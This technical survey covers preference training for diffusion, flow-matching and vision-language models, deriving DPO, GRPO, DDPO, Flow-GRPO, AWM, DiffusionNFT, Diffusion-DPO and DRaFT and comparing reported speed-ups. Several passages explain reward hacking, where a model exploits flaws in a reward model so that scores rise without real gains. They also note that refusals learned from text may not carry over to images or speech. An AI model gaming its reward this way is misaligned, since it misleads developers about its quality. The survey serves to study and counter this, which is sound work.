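# Preference alignment for multimodal and image-generation models

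## Image generators, vision-language models and preference training

Preference alignment trains a generative model to produce output that people prefer. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to imitate a large body of data. A text-to-image generator should produce pictures that match the request and look good, a model that answers questions about pictures should give answers that are true to the picture, and both should avoid doing harm. Pretraining alone does not ensure any of this. In *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) trace wrong object counts and colours to a training objective that favours likely images over faithful ones.

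Preference training methods come from text chatbots. Adapting them to pictures, video, speech and music took new mathematics for some models and mostly new data for others, because the models produce their output in different ways.

### Diffusion and flow matching

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image, video or sound remains. To train one, developers take a real image, spoil it with a known amount of noise and have a neural network predict what would undo the damage. Many recent generators use flow matching, a variant in which the spoiled image lies on a straight line between the clean image and pure noise:

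x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε, with t between 0 and 1

Here x_0 is the clean image, ε is Gaussian noise of the same size, and t sets how far along the line the sample lies. Along this line x_t changes at the constant rate ε − x_0, its velocity. The network v_θ, where θ stands for its weights, receives the noisy image, the time t and the prompt c, and training minimises the average of

‖ v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x_0) ‖²

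*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses exactly this form for an image model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Some papers reverse the direction of time, with noise at t = 0, which flips the sign of the velocity.

Generation starts from pure noise at t = 1. The network predicts the velocity, the sampler takes a small step in the opposite direction, x_(t−Δ) = x_t − Δ · v_θ(x_t, t, c), and the process repeats until t reaches 0. One step would be enough if the true path from each noise sample were straight and the network predicted it perfectly. But many different images could lie behind the same noisy x_t, and the prediction that minimises squared error is the average of their velocities. Early predictions therefore point towards a blur of all plausible images, and later steps fill in the detail. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model, takes 40 steps by default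 (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Flow-GRPO*).

The performance of straight-line training depends on how the timestep t is sampled. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) trained 61 formulations on two datasets and ranked them by image quality and prompt match. With t drawn uniformly, straight-line training had an average rank of 5.67, compared with 2.88 for an older noise-predicting recipe (lower is better). Drawing t more often from the middle of the range, where the prediction is hardest, gave straight-line training the best average rank, 1.54.

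Most generators work on a compressed version of the image, called its latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 numbers, and the autoencoder of the original latent diffusion model shrinks each side eightfold (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Visual Generation in the New Era*). At any moment t, the velocity v gives an estimate of the finished image, x_t − t · v, and of the noise, x_t + (1 − t) · v. Older diffusion models predict the noise instead of the velocity, and their standard sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step, so every step is a draw from a Gaussian distribution. The usual flow-matching sampler is deterministic once the initial noise is fixed.

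Generators commonly strengthen the prompt's effect during sampling through classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. In training, developers blank out the prompt in a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict both with and without it. At each sampling step the two predictions combine as

v_guided = v_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + s · [ v_θ(x_t, t, c) − v_θ(x_t, t, ∅) ]

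where ∅ is the empty prompt. A scale s of 0 ignores the prompt, 1 gives the ordinary prompted prediction, and anything above 1 extrapolates beyond it. The scale can be well above 1: Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajCFG*, take 5 as the baseline for the video generator Wan2.2-5B. The extrapolation sharpens the result because the unprompted prediction is an average over many possible prompts, and a step away from that average is a step towards what is specific to this one. *Momentum Guidance* (2026) gives this account and notes the price, which is often a loss of diversity. A generator thus has a dial that trades variety for fidelity before any preference training begins, and an experimenter who credits preference training with a gain needs a base model with that dial well set for comparison.

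### Vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) combines an image encoder with a language model so that it can answer questions about images in text. The encoder divides the image into patches and turns each into a vector. For example, an image of 336 by 336 pixels gives 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A connecting layer, often just a small network, converts these vectors to the size and format of the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes the image and question as one sequence and generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Models for sound use an audio encoder instead of an image encoder.

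Developers often build vision-language models in stages. They start with an image encoder, usually trained on captioned images, and a language model trained on text, which has often already had chat and safety training. They freeze both and train only the layer that connects them, using image captions. Next they unfreeze the language model, and sometimes the encoder, and train on questions and answers about images. Preference training, if they do any, comes last. Other developers mix images and text from early in pretraining.

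A unified model both understands and generates several media. Some generate images as another type of token, while others pass an internal plan to a diffusion or flow component that renders the image. Vision-language models are also used to grade images that other models generate.

### Preference training for text

The raw material is comparisons. A prompt c goes to the model twice, an annotator sees both answers and marks the better one. To turn such marks into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer x a hidden quality r(c, x) and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

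P(x_w beats x_l) = σ( r(c, x_w) − r(c, x_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. A reward model is a network that estimates the score r. Training raises the probability that this formula assigns to the annotators' choices, and the model can then score answers that no person has seen.

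The language model then trains to earn a high score. Left to itself, this invites reward hacking: the training score rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls, because the reward model is only an approximation and the language model finds its mistakes. The standard objective therefore subtracts a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's output distribution departs from that of the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training:

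maximise E[ r(c, x) ] − β · KL( p_θ ‖ p_ref )

A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started, so it has less freedom to increase the reward. The usual algorithm for this objective was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples answers, scores them and limits how far each update can move the model. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024), a survey since revised, notes that PPO takes a lot of compute and is hard to tune. Two simpler methods have replaced it for many uses.

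Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. The objective above has a known solution, in which the best model's probability for an answer is proportional to p_ref(x|c) · exp( r(c, x)/β ). Solved for r, this expresses the reward through the ratio p_θ/p_ref, plus a term that is the same for both answers and cancels when one subtracts them. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes a loss on the model itself:

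−log σ( β log [ p_θ(x_w|c) / p_ref(x_w|c) ] − β log [ p_θ(x_l|c) / p_ref(x_l|c) ] )

Training on this loss raises the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's, with each probability measured against the reference model's. It needs only a fixed set of pairs, which keeps costs low, but the pairs may come from an older or different model, and they become less representative of the model's own answers as training changes it.

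Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the reward and drops PPO's value network, a second network that estimates how much reward to expect. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each with the group:

A_i = ( R_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards )

Suppose a model gives four answers to an arithmetic problem, and the two right answers earn a reward of 1 while the two wrong ones earn 0. The right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so the update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the group provides no training signal.

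### What changes outside text

All these methods use the probability of an output. For a language model, this is the product of its token probabilities, and the same is true of image models that generate tokens. For a diffusion model, it is a sum over all the denoising paths that can end in the same image, which is infeasible to compute. Diffusion-DPO, the adaptation of DPO to image generators, therefore replaces the probabilities with a bound that it can estimate from denoising errors. A deterministic flow model avoids the sum, but the probability then depends on how the velocity field stretches and squeezes space along the path, which takes a lot of computation to estimate. Deterministic sampling also gives reinforcement learning less varied attempts to learn from, since all variety has to come from the initial noise. To deal with these problems, Flow-GRPO adds randomness to the sampling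 steps. The reward also arrives only with the finished image, so, as Lamba and colleagues observe, it does not show whether an early or a late step caused a fault.

Deciding what to reward is harder for images than for sums or programs, which can be checked against a right answer or a set of tests. A request for a lighthouse at dawn has many good results, and people with different tastes will disagree about them. Some qualities can still be checked. For prompts that specify a number of objects, Liu and colleagues in *Flow-GRPO* subtract the relative counting error from 1, so an image with three apples instead of four scores 0.75. Composition, lighting and style cannot be checked this way, so developers use reward models or a model judge, a general-purpose VLM that scores outputs in place of a person. Someone still has to decide which qualities matter most, and a different ranking would produce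 a different reward model and, eventually, different images. For one set of comparisons, Xu and colleagues had annotators put agreement with the prompt first, then freedom from structural distortion, then texture, and aesthetic appeal last.

Preference training for VLMs uses almost the same mathematics as for text models, because the output is still text. The problems come from the input. If a language model learned to refuse harmful requests before it was joined to an encoder, it learned this from written words. Images reach it as vectors from the connecting layer, which need not resemble those of any word, and spoken questions arrive by a similar route, so refusals learned from text are not guaranteed to carry over. Images also give attackers more options, because pixels, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts. Truthfulness can suffer too, because a language model has learned from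 text that kitchens have sinks and can mention one that the photograph does not show.

### Development from 2022 to 2026

In 2022 reinforcement learning from human feedback became the standard final training stage for chatbots, Stable Diffusion made a capable image generator publicly available, and the first flow-matching papers appeared. In 2023 came reward models for images, including ImageReward, and the first methods for reinforcement learning on diffusion models, DDPO and DPOK. In *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model*, Wu, Si and colleagues (2025) report that ImageReward's companion training method used 137,000 expert comparisons. Diffusion-DPO, released as a preprint in late 2023, made it possible to train on preference pairs without a reward model, and Stability AI applied it to the large versions of Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024. In May 2025 Flow-GRPO applied GRPO to flow models.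 By 2026 reinforcement learning was in use on production image models. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (May 2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage for both generation and editing, and a separate report on that stage followed in June. The field is still much smaller than language-model alignment. In *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, Liu and colleagues report that 93.5% of the alignment studies they counted on Google Scholar in January 2026 concerned language models and 6.5% concerned diffusion models.

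### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on how well these methods work comes from several kinds of study. Mathematical derivations establish what a training rule optimises and where it relies on an approximation, but a correctly derived rule can still optimise a poor reward. Human comparisons measure what a particular group of raters prefers on particular prompts, and how often a reward model predicts their choices. Training experiments give the best evidence of cause, because researchers change one ingredient and compare the resulting models. However, the scoring in these experiments is often automatic and sometimes similar to the reward used in training, so reward hacking can be mistaken for improvement.

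Developers' reports describe training at production scale, but the developer chooses the comparisons. Public votes, in which visitors pick the better of two unlabelled outputs, are harder for a developer to influence, but they rank whole products and cannot isolate the effect of one training stage. Diagnostic experiments look for the cause of an error by altering the input or the model's internal signals. If an answer stays the same after the experimenter removes the picture, the model did not need the picture to give it. Paired tests present the same request as text, as an image and as speech, so a difference in refusals suggests that the input channel is responsible. Audits and incidents involve deployed systems, with all their filters and hidden instructions in place. A single incident proves only that a failure is possible, but an audit with a well-chosen sample of prompts can estimate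 how often it occurs.

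## Derivations of reinforcement learning for denoising

Although the probability that a diffusion model generates a particular image is infeasible to compute, the probability of a single denoising step is easy to compute. In 2023 two research groups used this to train image generators with reinforcement learning, treating each denoising step as a separate decision.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

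A Markov decision process is a task in which an agent repeatedly sees a state, takes an action and moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and the action. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, describe denoising in these terms. With t counting the steps down from T to 0:

- The state is (c, t, x_t), which means the prompt, the time and the current noisy image.
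- The action is x_(t−1), the slightly less noisy image that comes next.
- The policy, which gives the probability of each action, is the model's own denoising step, p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t, c).
- The reward is r(x_0, c) after the last step and 0 after every earlier one.

The total reward of a run is then the score of the finished image, so a policy that gets more reward is a model that makes higher-scoring images.

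The gradient follows from the probability of a whole path from noise to image. This is the probability of the starting noise multiplied by the probabilities of all the steps. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the starting noise drops out because it does not depend on the weights θ. The result is

∇_θ E[ r(x_0, c) ] = E[ r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) ]

where the average on the right runs over paths that the current model generates. To estimate it, the trainer generates some images, keeps their intermediate stages and scores the results. No one has to add up all the paths that could have led to the same image. Black and colleagues call the method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, independently arrived at the same gradient, and they prove it on the condition that the path probability times the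 reward, and the gradient of this product, vary continuously with θ.

Each term in the sum is easy to compute because the standard diffusion sampler adds Gaussian noise at every step. The network predicts a mean μ_θ, the sampler adds noise of a fixed size σ_t, and so

log p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) = −‖ x_(t−1) − μ_θ(x_t, c, t) ‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant

The difference x_(t−1) − μ_θ is the random noise that the sampler added. When a run ends in a high reward, the update shifts the network's predictions in the direction of that run's noise, so the predictions themselves now include part of the change that the noise made.

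The formula uses the value of the reward but not its gradient, so any program that scores images can supply the reward. Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion with four rewards, which favored images with small JPEG files, large JPEG files, high predicted aesthetic ratings, or descriptions by the vision-language model LLaVA that were close to the prompt. The update follows the gradient of the expected reward equally well for all four, whether or not a higher reward is desirable.

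In its basic form, DDPO must discard each batch of images after one update, because the average must be taken over paths sampled from the current model. Black and colleagues also give a version that reuses a batch by multiplying each term by p_θ/p_old, the ratio of the step's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated the images. This correction becomes inaccurate when the two models are far apart, so this version clips the ratio, as PPO does.

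Black and colleagues mainly compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, an older method that treats the whole image as one action. It repeats ordinary diffusion training on the model's own images, giving more weight to those that score well. For a model with computable likelihoods, this weighting approximately maximises reward under a KL constraint. Black and colleagues argue that this justification does not carry over to diffusion models, because the denoising loss is only a bound on the log-likelihood. In their experiments, DDPO earned clearly higher rewards than the older method, even when that method was run for several rounds.

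DPOK's own contribution is the KL penalty. Ideally, the penalty would measure the difference between the trained and the pretrained model's finished images, but this again involves the infeasible sum over paths. Fan and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the finished images is at most the sum of the KL divergences at the individual steps, so DPOK penalises that sum instead. Two Gaussian steps with the same variance have a KL divergence of ‖ μ_θ − μ_pre ‖² / (2σ_t²), which takes very little computation. A small penalty guarantees similar images, but a large one does not prove that the images differ, since two models can reach the same images by different paths. To save computation, DPOK also omits the term of the penalty's gradient that arises because a change in θ changes which noisy images the model passes through. It therefore follows only an approximate gradient of its stated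 objective.

### Adding noise to flow models

For the deterministic sampler of a flow-matching model, σ_t is 0, and the formula for the log-probability divides by zero. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues replace the deterministic sampler during training with a stochastic one. In the notation of the previous section, where t runs from 1 (noise) to 0 (image) in steps of size Δ, the new step is

x_(t−Δ) = x_t − Δ · [ v + (σ_t² / 2t) · (x_t + (1 − t) v) ] + σ_t √Δ · z

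with v short for v_θ(x_t, t, c) and z for fresh Gaussian noise. Without σ_t, this is the ordinary sampler. The new one removes a little more of the estimated noise, x_t + (1 − t) v, than usual and puts fresh noise in its place. The amounts match: to first order in Δ, the extra removal reduces the variance by σ_t²Δ, and the fresh noise adds σ_t²Δ back.

As a result, the noisy images at each time t have the same marginal distribution as under the deterministic sampler, although any single image takes a different path. The distributions match exactly only if the steps are infinitely small and the network has learned the true velocities, but a real sampler with a handful of steps comes close.

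Liu and colleagues set the noise level to σ_t = a √( t/(1 − t) ), where a is a chosen constant. The noise level is therefore 3a at t = 0.9, a at t = 0.5 and a/3 at t = 0.1. Most of the variation enters early, before the composition is settled, and little enters when only fine detail remains.

Each step is now Gaussian, so the probability ratios are computable and the KL penalty has a closed form:

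KL = (Δ/2) · ( σ_t(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ_t )² · ‖ v_θ(x_t, t, c) − v_ref(x_t, t, c) ‖²

Apart from a known factor, this is the squared difference between the trained model's velocity and the reference model's. Computing it requires only one extra evaluation of the frozen reference network at each step.

Generating images takes the most compute in this training. Liu and colleagues found that they could generate the training images in 10 steps and still run the finished model with its usual 40. The 10-step images look worse, but GRPO only compares images within a group, and all of those are generated in 10 steps. Training this way raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% on GenEval, an automatic test of object counts, colours and positions.

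### One reward for every step

Suppose that Flow-GRPO generates four images for one prompt and that they earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are

(0.2 − 0.5)/0.3 = −1, (0.4 − 0.5)/0.3 ≈ −0.33 (twice), (1.0 − 0.5)/0.3 ≈ 1.67

Training makes the denoising steps that produced the last image more probable and those that produced the other three less probable. The two middling images count as slightly bad only because they are judged against the other images.

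Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward. Rewards of 0.52, 0.54, 0.54 and 0.60 would give exactly the same advantages as rewards spread ten times as widely in the same proportions, although the four images are nearly equal in quality. In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that very easy and very hard prompts tend to produce such narrow groups and so get too much weight. They subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation.

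A bigger weakness is that the reward arrives only after the final step. In a 10-step run, all ten steps behind the best image get its advantage of 1.67, including any step that damaged the picture. Damaging steps occur more often in poor images, so the error averages out, but only over many samples.

Researchers have proposed many remedies. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers on Flow-GRPO and its successors since mid-2025. One of the methods in their survey, DenseGRPO, gives each step its own reward. A reward model scores the current estimate of the finished image, x_t − t · v, before and after the step, and the change in score is the step's reward. If the score rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the reward is 0.2, and if it then falls to 0.45, the next step's reward is −0.05. However, early estimates are blurry, and a reward model trained on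 finished images may score them inaccurately. Another method, G²RPO, scores only finished images. It adds noise at one randomly chosen step and runs all the others deterministically, so differences in reward can be traced to that step.

### Training on finished images

Xue, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, attribute the inefficiency instead to the step probabilities themselves. Their argument uses the score, the direction in which a noisy image would become more probable. (This is unrelated to a reward model's score.) The score is another form of the velocity and equals the network's noise estimate divided by −t. In pretraining, the network learns the score at time t from pairs of a noisy image x_t and the clean image x_0. Xue and colleagues prove that maximising DDPO's step probability has the same optimum as learning the score from pairs of x_t and x_(t−Δ), where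 x_(t−Δ) is still noisy.

Both kinds of target are correct on average, but the noisy one has higher variance. At t = 0.5, the clean target has a variance of 4 in each coordinate of the image. By Xue and colleagues' formula, the noisy target's variance is higher by 3.2 with ten equal steps and by about 18 with forty. To check that the extra variance matters, they pretrained small image models with each kind of target on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64, two standard sets of tiny images. The models with noisy targets also improved, but took substantially longer to reach a given quality. The proof covers one step at a time and assumes unlimited data and no error from the finite step size.

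Their alternative, Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM), does not use the steps at all. It generates a group of finished images, computes their advantages, adds fresh noise to each image just as in pretraining, and minimises the average of

A_i · ‖ v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x_0) ‖²

This objective is the pretraining loss multiplied by the advantage. It makes the model more likely to generate images with a positive advantage and less likely to generate those with a negative one. Training no longer depends on how an image was generated, so the images can come from any sampler, including a fast deterministic one.

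AWM treats the whole image as one action, as reward-weighted regression did before Black and colleagues moved away from it. But reward-weighted regression never used negative weights, so the model could not learn what to avoid. Xue and colleagues also show that, for fresh images from the current model, DDPO's gradient is on average the same as that of the advantage-weighted loss with clean targets, up to a factor that depends on t. The old objection that the loss is only a bound on the likelihood still applies. In their experiments, they weight the loss by t instead of the (1 − t)/t that the bound prescribes, because t worked better.

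In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) also train on finished images with fresh noise added, and they avoid likelihoods altogether. They object that step-by-step methods tie training to slow stochastic samplers, complicate the use of classifier-free guidance, and adjust individual denoising steps without ensuring that the steps still reverse one consistent noising process.

DiffusionNFT first converts each reward into a number r between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the image is a good one:

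r = ½ + ½ · clip( (R − mean of the group's rewards) / Z, −1, 1 )

If the scale Z is 0.3, the four images from the example above get r = 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 1. The clipping means that the best image, 1.67 units above the mean, counts no more than one that is a single unit above it. The loss is then

r · ‖ v⁺ − (ε − x_0) ‖² + (1 − r) · ‖ v⁻ − (ε − x_0) ‖²

with v⁺ = v_old + β(v_θ − v_old) and v⁻ = v_old − β(v_θ − v_old)

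Here v_old is the velocity of the model that generated the images, and β is a constant, distinct from the β of the KL penalty, that sets the strength of the update. The positive velocity v⁺ lies on the trained model's side of v_old, and the negative velocity v⁻ is its reflection through v_old. For a good image, the loss pulls v⁺, and with it the trained model, towards the image. For a bad image, it pulls v⁻ towards the image, which moves the trained model the opposite way. For an image with r = ½, the two pulls cancel, leaving a penalty on any departure from the old model. Zheng and colleagues report that training collapsed when they used only the positive part.

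DiffusionNFT is close to AWM, though it is derived differently. Multiplying out the squares shows that the first update from the old model has the same form in both, except that DiffusionNFT uses 2r − 1 in place of the advantage. DiffusionNFT also adds a quadratic penalty on distance from the old model, so the push away from a bad image cannot grow without limit.

### Claimed speed-ups and a controlled comparison

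Both teams report that their methods are much more efficient than Flow-GRPO. The table lists their figures alongside those of Choi and colleagues, who varied the components separately. PickScore is a reward model trained on human choices between images, and FLUX is another open image generator.

| Study and method | Model | Training reward | Claimed speed-up over Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, AWM | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 16.5 times |
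| | | Text rendering | 19.1 times |
| | | PickScore | 34.7 times |
| | FLUX | Text rendering | 8.5 times |
| | | PickScore | 6.8 times |
| Zheng and colleagues, DiffusionNFT | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Four separate tasks | 3 to 25 times |
| Choi and colleagues, likelihood bound with deterministic sampling | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 4.7 times |
| Choi and colleagues, likelihood bound with stochastic sampling | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 1.2 times |

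These measurements come from the papers themselves, and they show how fast a model reaches a given score on the reward it trains on, not how fast it learns to make pictures that people prefer. The methods also differ from Flow-GRPO in ways other than the loss. AWM and DiffusionNFT both train without classifier-free guidance, which roughly halves the compute needed to generate an image. AWM's KL penalty pulls the model towards a running average of its own recent weights, while Flow-GRPO's pulls it towards the original model. AWM's penalty therefore restrains the model less, which may account for part of the speed.

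Training without guidance also makes the gains look larger. Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT raised GenEval from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The 0.24 is the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without guidance, and the same model scores 0.63 with guidance and no reinforcement learning.

Choi and colleagues compared four losses, two likelihood estimates and two samplers on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to find which of these choices was responsible for the speed. One estimate adds up the step probabilities, as Flow-GRPO does. The other is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a bound on the log-likelihood computed from the denoising error on the finished image. With the ELBO and deterministic sampling, all four losses reached final GenEval scores between 0.94 and 0.96, and leaving out PPO-style clipping did no harm.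 The researchers conclude that the likelihood estimate matters more than the loss.

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, training with the ELBO and stochastic sampling was only 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. Most of the 4.68-fold gain came from switching to the deterministic sampler, which needed 10 steps per image instead of about 40. The ELBO's main practical benefit may therefore be that it allows deterministic sampling, which methods based on step probabilities cannot use. Its accuracy as a likelihood does not seem to explain the benefit. Of the ELBO variants tested, only the two weighted by (1 − t)/t, the weighting that Xue and colleagues derive from the bound, did not train stably and well. Results also varied more between losses under stochastic sampling, where final GenEval scores ranged from 0.90 to 0.96.

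The size of AWM's advantage is also uncertain. In Choi and colleagues' comparison, AWM scored 0.89 on GenEval and 0.80 on text rendering, while Xue and colleagues report 0.985 and up to 0.96. Choi and colleagues note that their conclusions still need testing on other architectures, larger models and video.

Faster optimisation also lets a model exploit a flawed reward sooner. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that methods which train on finished images are prone to this because their reference model changes during training. If the reference follows the trained model too closely, each update can look small while the model drifts far from where it began. Zhu and colleagues add a KL penalty towards the original model with guidance on, and relax it early in training, when there is little to exploit. They report that this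 reduced reward hacking, which they checked with preference scores not used in training.

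## Derivations for preference pairs, reward gradients and steered sampling

Several methods align image generators without policy gradients. Diffusion-DPO trains on stored preference pairs without a reward model. ReFL, AlignProp and DRaFT train the generator using the gradient of a reward model. Steering methods apply the reward during sampling, without changing the generator's weights.

### From text DPO to denoising errors

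Diffusion-DPO adapts the DPO loss for text by a chain of substitutions, which Liu and colleagues set out in their survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models*. It first replaces the infeasible probability of an image with the probability of a whole path x_(0:T) from noise to image. With x^w for the preferred image, x^l for the rejected one and the prompt left out, the loss becomes

−log σ( β · E[ log ( p_θ(x^w_(0:T)) / p_ref(x^w_(0:T)) ) − log ( p_θ(x^l_(0:T)) / p_ref(x^l_(0:T)) ) ] )

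The average runs over the paths by which the model could have reached the two given images. Each log-ratio is a sum over T denoising steps, or T times the average step. Since −log σ is convex, moving these averages outside it gives an upper bound on the loss (Jensen's inequality). Diffusion-DPO minimises this bound by picking one step at random and multiplying its log-ratio by T.

Given a finished image, it is hard to sample the noisy stages the model would have passed through to produce it. Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to the image, as in pretraining. The two procedures agree for a model that reverses the noising process perfectly, but for a real model this is an approximation, and the result is no longer a strict bound.

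The remaining terms compare Gaussian distributions, so they reduce to squared errors. Write E_θ(x) = ‖ ε − ε_θ(x_t, t) ‖² for the trained model's error when it predicts the noise ε added to x, and E_ref(x) for the reference model's error. The final loss, in the form that Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, give it, is

−log σ( −s · [ ( E_θ(x^w) − E_ref(x^w) ) − ( E_θ(x^l) − E_ref(x^l) ) ] )

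where the scale s combines β, T and a weight for the timestep. A training step takes two evaluations of the trained network and two of the frozen one, and generates no images.

Suppose the reference model has an error of 0.100 on both images and s is 2000. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training brings the trained model's errors to 0.098 on the preferred image and 0.101 on the rejected one, the bracket is −0.002 − 0.001 = −0.003. The argument of σ is then 6, and the loss is about 0.0025. The pair's gradient weight has fallen to half a percent of its initial value, so the pair now contributes very little to training.

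Now suppose the errors are 0.102 on the preferred image and 0.107 on the rejected one. The bracket is 0.002 − 0.007 = −0.005, the argument of σ is 10, and the loss is about 0.00005. The loss is lower than before, even though the model has become worse at denoising the preferred image, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. An error cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit, so raising the error on the rejected image is an easy way to widen the gap. Two images for the same prompt often have much in common, so this can also raise the error on the preferred one.

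### Results and repairs

In the original experiments with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an open image generator, human raters preferred the model trained with Diffusion-DPO to the original model. Later comparisons, which rely mostly on reward models, show that the benefit depends on the base model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, scored several versions of SDXL and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 with five automatic measures on three prompt sets. Diffusion-DPO beat ordinary fine-tuning in all fifteen comparisons on SDXL but lost all fifteen on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The difference is probably due to the training data, Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between images from an early SDXL and a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Imitating such images, as ordinary fine-tuning does, can improve the older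 model a lot, but SDXL has less to gain.

Kang and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to differences between timesteps. They treat E_ref(x) − E_θ(x) as a reward for one step and measured it on 500 image pairs in each of ten time intervals. Its typical size varies greatly and is small at the early, noisy steps, where the composition takes shape, so those steps have little influence on the loss. To correct this, they sample the early steps more often and give them a larger weight.

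Kang and colleagues also update the reference model during training. Copying the current model into the reference every 32 iterations ruined the images, because the reference drifted and no longer restrained the model being trained. They therefore freeze the reference once its estimated divergence from the original model passes a threshold.

With both changes, the average win rate over Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts rose from 69.4% to 78.8%. These win rates come from reward models, not human raters, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 76.8%. On two other prompt sets, the modified method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 5.9 and 0.3 points.

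Li and colleagues change the divergence instead. They argue that Diffusion-DPO approximately minimises the forward KL divergence from the ideal distribution to the model's. This cost is high wherever the model neglects an image that the ideal distribution favours, so a model of limited capacity spreads itself over everything people might like. The reverse KL divergence is high where the model produces images that the ideal distribution does not favour, and it leads the model to concentrate on the main peak. With u for the argument of σ in the Diffusion-DPO loss, their loss for a pair is

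σ(u) · log[ σ(u) / (1 − α) ] + σ(−u) · log[ σ(−u) / α ]

This loss is lowest at u = log[ (1 − α)/α ], which is 4.6 for their setting of α = 0.01. Beyond that point it rises again, whereas the Diffusion-DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens. In the worked example, it is 0.004 for the errors 0.098 and 0.101, and 0.010 for the errors 0.102 and 0.107, so the better outcome has the lower loss. The underlying problem remains because the loss still depends only on the gap. Errors of 0.102 and 0.1043 would reach the minimum even though the preferred image is modelled worse than at the start.

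The new loss raised the ImageReward score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts from −0.15 to 0.54, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 0.08. Li and colleagues also report that people preferred its images to those of every rival method in a study with 100 prompts. On the much stronger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, however, plain DPO achieved more than 90% of the new loss's ImageReward gain on every prompt set. The theory behind the loss also doesn't match the training data, because the forward-KL result assumes many images per prompt, drawn from the reference model, and the data contain pairs of images from other models.

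### Backpropagating the reward

Most reward models for images are neural networks, so they provide a gradient: the change to each pixel that would raise the score fastest. The sampler is differentiable too. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) therefore treat sampling as one long function of the weights θ, the prompt and the starting noise, and follow

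∇_θ r( sample(θ, c, x_T), c )

They call the method DRaFT. AlignProp, developed separately, also scores the finished image and sends the gradient back through the denoising chain.

Backpropagation needs the intermediate values of every layer at every step, and a 50-step sampler runs the whole network 50 times. Two techniques reduce the memory required. Gradient checkpointing stores only the input to each step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights W and trains a small correction, so each layer uses the weights W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices.

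With these techniques Clark and colleagues could backpropagate through the full chain, but they got better results from DRaFT-K, which backpropagates through only the last K steps. Full backpropagation sometimes produced exploding gradients. If each step amplified the gradient by 10%, for example, 50 steps would amplify it 117-fold. K = 1 gave the best reward for a given amount of compute. DRaFT-LV refines the method by adding fresh noise to the finished image several times, denoising each copy in one step, and summing the gradients. With two copies, it was about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1 while using 10% more compute.

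To avoid the long chain, the earlier method ReFL instead stops sampling at a random late step, forms a one-step estimate of the finished image, scores that estimate, and backpropagates through the single step. Clark and colleagues describe ReFL and DRaFT with one algorithm, in which ReFL restricted to the last step is identical to DRaFT-1.

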